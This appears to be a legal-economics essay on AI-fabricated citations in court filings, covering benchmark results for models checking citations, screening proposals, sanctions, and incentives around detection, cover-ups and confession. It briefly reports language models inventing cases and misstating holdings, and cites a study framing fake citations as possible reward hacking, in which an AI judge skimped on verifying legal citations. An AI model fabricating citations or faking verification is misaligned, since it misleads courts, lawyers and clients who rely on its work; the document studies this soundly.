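Clerks and judges earn nothing extra for finding a fake citation, and checking takes time away from other cases. Checking habits differ between courts. According to *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, the federal appeals judge Guido Calabresi has his clerks check the citations in every brief, and they read first for reliability, not substance. The judge in *Nuvola* found the fakes by looking up and reading the key cases, which would have missed an invented case cited only in passing.

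Court filings misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, recalls in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* that many filings cited cases that did not support the argument, and that opposing lawyers or her clerks sometimes pointed this out. Nobody knows how often such citations went unchallenged.

If a judge misses a fake citation, it enters the ruling, as happened in Nimat Shahid's case in Georgia, and then only an appeal is likely to remove it. Judges' offices can also introduce fake citations. Illinois Courts notes that two federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff used AI tools that fabricated citations.

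### What automated checkers find

The most detailed test of automated checking is LePhantomCite, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues at Princeton released in June 2026. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a real case decided. The researchers checked these statements by hand and found only 42 correct.

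Each model examined 390 of the texts, once unaided and once as an agent that could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading an opinion. Recall is the share of errors the model found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The last column of the table can be calculated from recall and precision.

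| Model | Recall, unaided | F1, unaided | Recall, agent | F1, agent | Agent's false alarms per 100 errors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 45.2% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 32.0% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 37.4% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 160 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 206 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 20.7% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 301 |
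| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 62.8% | 68.8% | 20 |

Database access raised every model's recall, but two models produced so many more false alarms that their F1 scores fell. Claude Code, a commercial agent that ran in its own framework, missed more errors than GPT-5 but was right far more often when it flagged one.

Recall also depends heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
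|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name of one case, volume and page of another | 100% | 83.8% |
| Right case, wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Wrong page references are hard to catch mainly because many opinions have page numbers only in the commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Misrepresented holdings matter more, because they can change the outcome of a case, and even GPT-5 missed about one in six. Demir found that requiring two different kinds of model to agree on a holding halved the number of wrong citations accepted. But the most cautious model in that study rejected every option in 26.2% of the questions that contained the right holding.

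Some AI errors contain no false citation. Slaw counts 28 Canadian decisions in which a court or tribunal flagged AI misuse other than an invented case. In one, a man without a lawyer relied on six real sections of British Columbia's Strata Property Act but misstated the contents of all six. A tool that only checks whether a source exists would not have caught these errors.

### False alarms in ordinary briefs

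About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false (1,107 of 4,499), a much higher share than in an ordinary court file. If the test texts had the same mix, GPT-5 raised about 0.4 false alarms per correct citation and Claude Code about 0.06. On a careful lawyer's brief with 20 genuine citations, GPT-5 would then raise about eight false alarms and Claude Code about one. Newer models may do better, but real briefs are also harder to check. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically had two citations, and the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations.

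Many false alarms have mundane causes. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), the reviewer saw a tool reject a genuine case because the brief had abbreviated "United States Department of Justice". Other flags catch real errors that people made without AI. The Princeton agent found more than ten of these in the old briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" typed for "276 F.3d 659".

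Checkers can also accept citations too readily. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge with web search classed 57.49% of legal citations as real, compared with 33.69% of academic and 27.19% of medical ones, but it put less effort into verifying the legal ones. A single search will often confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming the cited volume and page, so some of the legal citations the judge classed as real were probably false.

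When fabricated references are rare, a checker's false alarms can outnumber them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 academic surveys of AI research, put the share of fabricated references at 17%. The researchers revised this to about 0.14% after rereading the reference lists from their source files. A court that published an uncorrected count like this would accuse more than a hundred honest authors for every dishonest one.

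### Screening when a paper is filed

Automated citation screening by courts is still mostly a proposal. NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation* describes how Texas courts use software to verify that electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance, and a citation lookup could run at the same point. Princeton CITP suggests flagging problems at or before filing. Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, also proposes requiring filers to submit the cited cases with the brief, so that software can compare the two. A checker described in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) takes about eight minutes per document and checks whether each case exists and whether it supports the text. The team tried it on 26 real filings with false citations, but the announcement gives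 no accuracy figures.

In a 2025 survey cited by the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*, 17% of courts used generative AI and 70% barred their staff from using it. From January 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation in their filings, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

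Screening would spare the opponent and the clerk most of the search, and the filer would learn of the mistake before anyone relied on it. But filers may stop checking because the court will do it for them. If the court only returns a flagged brief for correction, filers face almost no penalty for not checking, and the errors the software misses go through. A small charge for each confirmed fake would give filers some reason to keep checking.

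### Whether the other side must check

Since 2025, American judges have increasingly blamed lawyers for failing to notice an opponent's fakes. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined the lawyer who filed them $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which seemed to have learned of the fakes only from the court. Two federal trial courts, in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* and *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, said the defendants could have flagged the false citations and told lawyers to do so in future.

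The judge in *Nuvola* fined the lawyer who had filed the fake citations $1,000, ordered him to give five talks on the dangers of AI and referred him to the state's professional regulator. She also called the opposing lawyer's failure to notice them "troubling", writing that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". In her view, a lawyer's duty to answer the other side's arguments includes a basic check of the cases cited. She did not sanction the opposing lawyer for failing to check, because he had cited nothing false himself.

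Later courts have taken a similar view. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago said that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch two non-existent cases "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The judges in *Landberg* reprimanded two opposing lawyers at the hearing, and one of them promised to check every case from then on, even those cited for general principles.

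Clients can be harmed when their lawyers miss an opponent's fake citations. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dispute over a pet dog between Leslie Munoz and her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to Torres's lawyer, who replied without noticing and later drafted a proposed order that relied on both. The trial judge adopted the order. On appeal, Torres argued that a ruling could not rest on fictitious cases. The court agreed but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

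That lawyer had at least put the fake citations in her own document. Hoffee and Berman (2026) conclude in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* that Rule 11 probably does not reach a lawyer who merely overlooks fakes in an opponent's filing, because the rule covers what a lawyer presents to the court. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Supporters of such sanctions mainly argue that a lawyer who represents a client properly reads the opponent's cases anyway. That argument is good for the cases that matter, but much weaker for the fifteenth citation supporting a rule that nobody disputes.

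If a full check of an opponent's brief costs $500 and one brief in 20 contains a false citation, checking every brief costs $10,000 for each faulty brief found. That is twice the $5,000 harm assumed in the earlier examples, and the innocent side pays it. At $50 a check, the cost falls to $1,000 and a duty to check looks worthwhile, although the filer can still check more cheaply, having supposedly read the cases already. A sensible duty would cover the cases central to the dispute, plus a quick automated lookup of the rest where a lawyer has access to one.

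### Paying the finder

A court that refuses fees to a lawyer who noticed nothing, as in *Noland*, in effect rewards lawyers who do notice. But an ordinary fee award repays only the hours that the misconduct caused, not the time a lawyer spent checking 19 clean briefs before finding a bad one. In the example above, a lawyer with no other motive would check every brief only if each discovery paid more than $10,000 when a check costs $500, or more than $1,000 when it costs $50.

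Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that private enforcers should keep the fines they secure. William Landes and Richard Posner replied a year later, in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, that this could produce too much enforcement. A fine set high to make up for rare detection leads more people to search for violations, so detection stops being rare while the fine stays high. A bounty on fabricated citations would also give people a motive to present typing errors as fabrications. If the award were based on hours instead, a lawyer who spotted a fake early could earn more by staying silent while the hours add up. A fixed payment for prompt notice of a confirmed fake would avoid that, and courts could deny it to anyone who delayed reporting.

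### Why nobody knows the detection probability

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. That rate is compatible with very different detection probabilities. If one case in 10,000 contained a false citation, there were 4,000 such cases and courts caught about 24% of them. If one in 1,000 did, courts caught about 2.4%.

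The count is also uneven. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases in Charlotin's database, although Hicks notes that the vast majority of American cases are filed in state courts. State judges may catch fewer fakes, write fewer opinions about them, or publish opinions where trackers don't look. Stanford CIS found that 90% of the firms involved in 114 American cases were solo practices or small firms. Large firms may check their work better, or their opponents may be less able to afford to check it.

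Trends in recorded cases have the same weakness. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen cases decrease this year and attributes this to greater awareness and better models. Yet 1,264 of the 2,203 matters that Demir took from Charlotin's database date from 2026. Even a clear fall could mean either that lawyers make fewer errors or that readers catch fewer of them.

A random audit of filings could measure what share of false citations anyone notices and what share lead to a penalty. Researchers would draw filings at random, check every citation, and wait for the cases to end before counting. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of filings contain a false citation, 10,000 filings yield about 100, and if 25 of those led to a penalty, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 17% to 33%. An automated check that takes eight minutes per document would need about 1,300 hours of computing,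 and people would then have to review every flag. Sampling more heavily from courts and types of filer with more errors would reduce the work.

Similar errors have appeared in judges' decisions. A Canadian legal research company checked nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions and found that 38, or about 1.5%, matched a case name with the wrong citation code, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*.

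A cheaper method comes from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that opposing lawyers find 60 fakes in a set of briefs, clerks working separately find 40, and 20 are on both lists. The lawyers found half of the clerks' 40, so they probably found half of all the fakes, which puts the total at about 120. Together the two groups found 80, so they missed about 40. This estimate assumes that a fake found by one group is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice both groups catch the obvious ones, so the true number missed would be higher.

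### Certainty against severity

In the simple model, halving the probability of detection and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged. Research on crime suggests that people do not respond equally to the two. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the evidence that certain punishment deters crime is far more consistent than the evidence that severe punishment does. He added that the evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, not the chance of being punished afterwards. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and much less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

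Two studies suggest that policing can deter crime more than longer sentences do. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75% relative to other blocks, with no appreciable effect further away. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, who face much longer sentences once they turn 18. The odds of offending fell by only about 2% at that age, and the estimates rule out a fall of 11% or more. Longer sentences do deter crime in some settings. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by 17% to 20% among people who already had two strikes and faced 25 years to life for a third.

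The finding on certainty of punishment probably applies to lawyers better than the finding on severity. A longer prison sentence adds years in the distant future, to which impatient young people give little weight. A bigger fine is due immediately, and lawyers have careers to lose. The weak effects of long sentences are therefore poor evidence that raising a fine from $1,000 to $10,000 would do nothing. Frequent detection can deter anyone who notices it, but a lawyer filing a brief cannot see whether anyone will check it, as a thief can see a police officer on the corner. Courts would have to announce their audits to get a comparable effect.

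Frequent small penalties do not always work. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers random drug tests and a few days in jail for each violation. In a randomised trial, 21% of its participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of the comparison group. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other places found no overall reduction in arrests.

### Professionals under inspection

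Studies of people whose job is to check or account for something are more closely related to careless delegation. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covered road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, where the usual chance of a government audit was 4%. Telling some villages in advance that they would certainly be audited cut unexplained spending by about eight percentage points, though a good deal of money still went missing.

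Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they randomly assigned some of 473 plants to a new system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other technicians repeated a random share of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants cut their emissions.

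Repeating a measurement is much like looking up a citation again, so this is probably the best available evidence for random audits of briefs. But the repeat checks were introduced together with changes in who chose and paid the auditors, so the effect of the checks alone is unknown. The earlier false readings were also largely deliberate, and people who misreport results on purpose may respond to inspection more than people who forget to check.

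Company auditing offers evidence of how inspection affects professional work. The US audit regulator inspects firms that audit companies listed in America, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. These measures are indirect, since auditors might also issue more warnings to protect themselves. Inspectors can check an auditor's working papers to see what work was done, whereas a legal brief doesn't show whether anyone read the cases it cites. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the American market in the years around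 the start of inspections, and that they tended to do poorer work than those who stayed.

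## How large the penalty should be and when it should be reduced

In theory, the right penalty is the harm divided by the probability of detection, but no judge knows that probability. American judges have instead looked at the penalties other judges imposed, counted the false items in a brief, or added up what the opposing party spent. Their penalties have ranged from $500 to more than $110,000.

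### What American courts charge

The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted the amounts in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. Of 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, 158 had a dollar figure above $1. The median was $3,000, and 69 were for $5,000 or more. The other 429, nearly three quarters, had no such figure. The database includes warnings and orders that only demand an explanation, and some judges may have set an amount later. So $3,000 is typical only of the lawyers who had to pay.

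The median also combines fines with fee awards. A judge chooses the size of a fine, whereas a fee award depends on the opposing lawyers' hours and rates. Separate medians would be more useful, especially because the largest totals are mostly fees.

Penalties seem to have risen. Bloomberg Government reports that a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025. By October, a federal court in Oklahoma put it at $1,500 to $15,000. Some fines were still small. A remorseful Connecticut lawyer had to pay $500 (Sawicki, 2025, *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit*). A month later, a Mississippi lawyer had to pay more than $20,000 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps*).

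With a one-in-four chance of detection, a $3,000 penalty is high enough only if the harm is $750 or less. Opponents often lose more than that. In a Florida case, Tesla asked for $1,096 for more than five hours spent dealing with the other side's fake citations, according to Internet Cases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing*. In *Yi-Sheng Fang, et al. v. Hechalou US LLC* (2025), the opposing side claimed $4,837 for about ten hours of lawyer and paralegal time, close to the $5,000 assumed in the earlier examples. Neither figure includes the judge's time.

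### Fines at the judge's discretion

A judge who has discretion over the penalty can tailor it to the person. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered a New York lawyer who had drafted a false filing to pay an organisation for lawyers in her own field, but did not fine the local lawyer who worked with her.

Because of this freedom, similar conduct leads to very different fines. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500, or about $119 per error, for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. Hersh had filed the brief to defend a colleague whom a lower court had sanctioned for failing to investigate a client's claims.

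Judges often look to earlier fines for guidance. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma listed previous amounts before setting its own. This keeps fines roughly consistent, but if the early ones were too low, later judges repeat the mistake. *Mata* is a common reference point, but Judge Castel's $5,000 penalty took into account heavy publicity that the hundredth lawyer to be fined does not face.

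### Oregon's price list

Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) of Oregon's Court of Appeals, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, set penalties of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or false statement of law. The lawyer in that case owed $2,000 because he had cited two invented cases and attributed one invented rule to a real case. The court chose these amounts after reading other courts' decisions, which imposed penalties of $1,000 to $10,000, so the amounts are based on custom rather than an estimate of harm or the chance of detection.

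Suppose a brief cites one invented case, misquotes two real ones and misstates the holding of another. The penalty is $500 for the invented case, $1,000 for each misquotation and $1,000 for the misstated holding, for a total of $3,500. A higher penalty for a false quotation than for an invented case makes economic sense, whether or not the court intended it. If the two do equal harm but readers notice the false quotation half as often, its penalty should be twice as large.

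A penalty for misstating the law could punish an honest misreading. The Oregon Judicial Department's notice to people who use AI for court filings reduces that risk by requiring only that a paraphrase of a real case be "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says".

The formula has no general ceiling, but the court capped the fine in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, where a brief contained at least 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations. The formula gave at least $16,500, but the judges stopped at $10,000 and did not count the misdescribed cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

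The formula also doesn't seem to apply to everyone. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) charged a plaintiff without a lawyer a flat $500 for a brief with several citations to invented or unrelated cases. The state's Supreme Court also fined one party $500 and dismissed another party's petition, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

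Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke, of the federal trial court in Oregon, adopted the same rates in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, as Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) explains. The table compares the formula's results with the fines courts imposed, excluding fee awards.

| Case | False items | Price under Oregon's formula | Fine imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ringo* | 2 invented cases, 1 false statement of law | $2,000 | $2,000 |
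| *Mata* | 7 invented cases | at least $3,500 | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette* | 15 invented cases, 8 false quotations | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| *Doiban* | at least 15 invented cases, 9 false quotations | at least $16,500 | $10,000 |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, 4 false statements of law | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| *Mattox* | 14 invented cases, 6 false quotations, 8 misstatements of law | $21,000 | $6,000 |

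The formula sets high penalties for briefs full of errors but low ones for briefs with one or two, which are what better AI systems produce. A 20-citation brief drafted with GPT-5.1 would contain about 1.3 false citations on average, for a penalty of roughly $660. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, a lawyer who doesn't check the brief would expect to pay about $165, far less than the $500 a check costs.

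Briefs with few errors are also harder to catch. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of noticing any given fake and that, once someone notices one, the court finds the rest and fines the lawyer $500 for each. A lawyer who files one fake then faces an expected penalty of $50. A lawyer who files 15 has a 79% chance of being caught and faces an expected penalty of about $5,960, or nearly $400 per fake. Harm rises less steeply with the number of fakes, since one is enough to cause a hearing. A fixed fine for any filing with a false citation, plus an amount for each fake, would be closer to *h*/*p*.

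Clarke had a different objection to relying on the price list alone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, so some might decide that $500 per fake is a fair price for handing their research to a chatbot. In the economic model, that calculation is fine as long as the price is high enough. A known price even helps, because people can't respond to a penalty they can't predict. But $500 is low and doesn't account for fakes that nobody catches. Clarke's remedy was to add the opponents' legal fees.

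### Fee awards

A fee award starts from the loss. The largest award in this field before *Couvrette* was in *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. A lawyer, James Martin Paul, had used ChatGPT in eight related cases and left a paralegal to draft the papers and check the citations. After an opponent exposed the false citations on 25 April 2025, Paul submitted seven more filings with invented cases or quotations, including his response to the judge's order to explain the earlier ones.

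The judge dismissed the four cases before him, though the clients may refile them, and ordered Paul to pay for all the time the defendants' lawyers had spent responding to the affected filings. The fees and costs came to $85,567.75, according to Mealey's *Judge Sanctions Lawyer $85,567.75 For ‘Bad Faith’ After Repeated AI Errors* (2025).

The Supreme Court limits awards under federal courts' inherent power to costs directly caused by the misconduct, so an award may compensate but not punish. The Florida judge doubted that the defendants deserved everything they claimed. Their lawyers would have spent some of the claimed hours anyway, and a paralegal or junior lawyer could have done part of the research.

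A fee award is therefore at most *h*, not *h*/*p*. If one false filing in four leads to an award, careless lawyers as a group pay for a quarter of the losses they cause. At that rate, *h*/*p* for the $4,837 loss in *Fang* is about $19,350, so a court that awarded the fees would have to add a fine of about $14,500 to reach that amount.

Fee awards also tend to leave out the court's time. That time rarely has a price, but it did in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where a special master, an outside adjudicator whom the parties pay, dealt with the false citations. Charlotin records a total of $31,100 against the two law firms responsible. According to Vaquill, $26,100 of that covered the special master's fees and $5,000 went to the other side's lawyers. Some of the special master's work may have concerned the underlying dispute, but the case still suggests that compensating only the opponent can miss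 a large part of the harm.

Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) notes in *Williams v. Honl* that a self-represented party cannot recover attorney fees in Oregon. If courts relied only on fee awards, a party who cited fake cases against an opponent without a lawyer would pay nothing, even though that opponent is the least able to expose the fakes.

*Williams* is also the first case in which Oregon's appeals court chose between awarding fees and applying its schedule of fines. The brief cited nine cases, and for six of them it included invented quotations or rules that could not plausibly be found in the case. The court struck the brief and ordered the lawyers responsible to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of the other side's work. Most of that time had gone into an answering brief that was no longer of any use.

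The court imposed no fine beyond the fee award, which it thought significant, and it was confident that the lawyer would not do it again. But that addresses only specific deterrence, the effect on this lawyer. Other lawyers learn from *Williams* that if someone notices a brief full of false law, the lawyer who filed it will pay about the amount of the opponent's legal bill.

A fine added to a fee award can bring the total closer to *h*/*p*. In *Mattox*, the lawyers had to pay $6,000 in punitive sanctions and more than $23,000 of the other side's legal fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025). If the fees covered the whole harm, the combined $29,000 would equal *h*/*p* at a detection probability of about 80%. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati went further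 and ordered two lawyers to pay their opponents' full fees for three appeals and double costs, plus $15,000 each to the court, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

### Pricing the cover-up

Penalties also affect what people do after a careless filing. A lawyer who learns that a brief cites an invented case can admit it, keep quiet or defend the citation. If the penalty is $10,000 per false citation regardless of what the lawyer does next, defending the citation adds nothing to the penalty and might avoid it. Marginal deterrence means punishing worse conduct more severely, so that someone who has already done wrong still has a reason not to do worse. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper who is deciding whether to kill the victim.

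They also point out that the law may have to set the penalty for the lesser act too low to deter it, in order to leave room for much higher penalties for the worse one. Penalties for careless delegation leave plenty of room at the moment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum 37 times as large.

That maximum comes from *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery. Vaquill reconstructs the events from the court's orders. In January 2025 the plaintiffs filed a motion that cited two non-existent cases. The penalty for those two would have been $1,000 at the rates Oregon later adopted. On 4 April the defendants pointed them out, and on the same day the plaintiffs filed a brief that cited seven more. A notice of corrections three weeks later did not mention the fakes. In May the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed a third brief that cited another six and included invented quotations.

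The defendants then sent Brigandi a draft motion for sanctions. He refused to accept any sanctions and filed amended briefs, which deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established. "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup", Clarke wrote. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that Clarke also noted a "total lack of remorse".

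Two orders, in December 2025 and March 2026, brought the total to $110,204.38, of which $94,704.38 was for the defendants' legal fees. Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. The $15,500 fine was calculated by applying Oregon's rates to 15 false cases and eight false quotations, with no surcharge for the cover-up. The cover-up still increased the overall penalty, because the additional filings contained more false items, the defendants' lawyers worked more hours, and the failure to correct the record was one of the reasons for dismissal.

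Fee awards provide some marginal deterrence automatically, because evasion takes up the opponent's time. But they don't punish a lie that is quick to expose, so a court that wants to deter such lies has to add a penalty for the lie itself.

Dismissal is a less targeted penalty, because the client bears it. In *Couvrette*, there was evidence that the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and Rule 11 does not allow a court to fine a represented client for bad legal arguments. In *Williams*, nothing suggested that the client was involved, and the court refused to dismiss her appeal.

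### Repeat offenders

Oregon's court described its penalties as reasonable at least for a lawyer's apparent first offence, which leaves room for higher ones for repeat offences. Whether a court should impose them depends on whether the ordinary penalty is high enough. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if the expected penalty already equals the harm, charging repeat offenders more deters them too much. But most ordinary penalties for false citations seem to be too low, and in that case higher penalties for repeat offenders add deterrence, because being caught once also raises the penalty for any later violation. A record also identifies people who are more likely than average to offend again.

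A further reason applies to careless delegation. Someone who has learned that an AI system invented cases in one brief should expect it to invent more in the next, so checking prevents more harm than before. For that reason, Paul's filings after 25 April were worse than his earlier ones, even though they contained the same kind of errors.

Escalating the penalty makes more sense for conduct after a warning than for repetition before anyone complains. In *Mattox*, a single lawyer signed 11 faulty papers before the other side first said that it could not find the cases. The court treated the repetition as a sign of recklessness. It shows a habit but not a refusal to learn, and a per-item penalty or a fee award already covers each paper. The motion in which the lawyer described invented cases as "clerical and formatting errors" came after that warning, so it is a better reason to escalate.

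Courts can also make a repeat offence easier to detect. The Florida judge ordered Paul to attach a copy of the sanctions order to any new case he files in that court for two years, so opponents and judges will know to check his citations. This raises *p* where errors are most likely and takes almost no effort.

The court in *Whiting* raised the fine to $15,000 because it thought the continuous stream of new cases showed that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". This is weak evidence, since more lawyers use AI each year and more readers look for its mistakes, so cases could keep arriving even if fines had made each lawyer more careful. But the court's conclusion is plausible, because a few thousand dollars is below *h*/*p* on almost any reasonable estimate.

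### Confessing before anyone notices

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 how to reward people who report themselves. As Polinsky and Shavell explain the argument, an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay *p* × *f*, the probability of detection times the fine. If the penalty for those who confess before detection is just below that amount, the offender will confess, and deterrence hardly changes because the expected payment is almost the same. With a $20,000 fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, silence costs $5,000 on average, so the penalty after a confession could be $4,900. This penalty can be much lower than the fine because someone who confesses is certain to pay it.

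Self-reporting saves the cost of finding the offender and replaces an uncertain penalty with a definite sum. It may also limit the harm, as when a ship's owner gives early notice of an oil spill. Limiting the harm could be the main benefit for a false citation, because a confession the next morning might spare the opponent the ten hours that the lawyers in *Fang* spent.

With a $3,000 fine and the same chance of detection, halving the fine for lawyers who come forward would be too small a discount. They would pay $1,500 if they confessed but only $750 on average if they stayed quiet, so a lawyer who cared only about the fine would stay quiet. Lawyers do have other reasons to confess, because knowingly leaving a false citation in place breaches their duty of candour and puts their licence at risk.

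Carelessness complicates the theory, because a person who never checked does not know whether there is anything to confess. Suppose a lawyer starts to worry the day after filing an unchecked 20-citation brief that has a 22% chance of containing a fake. The fine is $20,000 and the chance of detection is one in four, so the expected fine for a fake is $5,000. A check still costs $500. Doing nothing costs 0.22 × $5,000 = $1,100 on average. Checking, and confessing to any fake for a reduced fine of $4,900, costs an average of $500 + 0.22 × $4,900 = $1,578, so the lawyer will not check.

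At a charge of $2,000, checking late costs $940 on average and becomes worthwhile. Checking before filing would have cost $500, so the low charge gives nobody a reason to delay the check. A generous discount for confessing before detection therefore does little to make people less careful, as long as they still pay something when they confess.

### Discounts after detection

Courts mostly offer leniency after an opponent or a judge has found the false citation. By then the probability of detection, *p*, is close to one and much of the harm has happened, so the argument for rewarding self-reporting no longer applies.

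*Fletcher* shows that candour can still reduce a penalty after the court has found the errors. When the judges listed the errors, Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and she did not mention AI. When they asked more questions, she named several legal databases. The judges checked the summaries in three of them for every case she had cited and did not find the false quotations. She then admitted using AI but said it was only to organise her arguments, which the judges did not believe. Had she been more forthcoming, "it is likely that the court would have imposed lesser sanctions", according to the opinion as Vaquill quotes it.

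In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a 2026 immigration case in the federal appeals court in San Francisco, lawyers described AI errors as typographical, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had filed a motion to correct the brief, and the judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised in that motion. The judges also told other lawyers that there is "no upside" to denying that they used AI.

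Denial has an upside whenever it might succeed. Suppose an honest admission costs $1,000, a failed denial costs $2,500, and a successful denial costs nothing. Denial is cheaper on average if it works more than 60% of the time. If half of all denials succeed, the penalty for a failed one must be more than twice the penalty for an admission to make admission cheaper on average.

A court can create that gap by lowering the penalty for an admission or raising the penalty for a failed denial, and the choice affects how carefully people check. A lawyer who decides not to check, and plans to admit it if caught, considers only the penalty for an admission. Cutting that penalty from $3,000 to $1,000 reduces the expected penalty for carelessness from $750 to $250. Leaving it at $3,000 and charging $7,500 for a failed denial gives the same incentive to be honest and keeps the expected penalty at $750.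 Discounts after detection therefore encourage candour but reduce care, a problem that a surcharge for evasion avoids.

A small discount is still justified for a lawyer who answers truthfully at once. An offender should pay for the cost of the proceedings as well as the harm, and a prompt, truthful answer spares the court the work that the judges did in *Fletcher*. The penalty can fall by the value of that work. It should not fall because the lawyer is sorry or has adopted a new office policy. Either may mean this lawyer needs less deterring, but does not deter anyone else.

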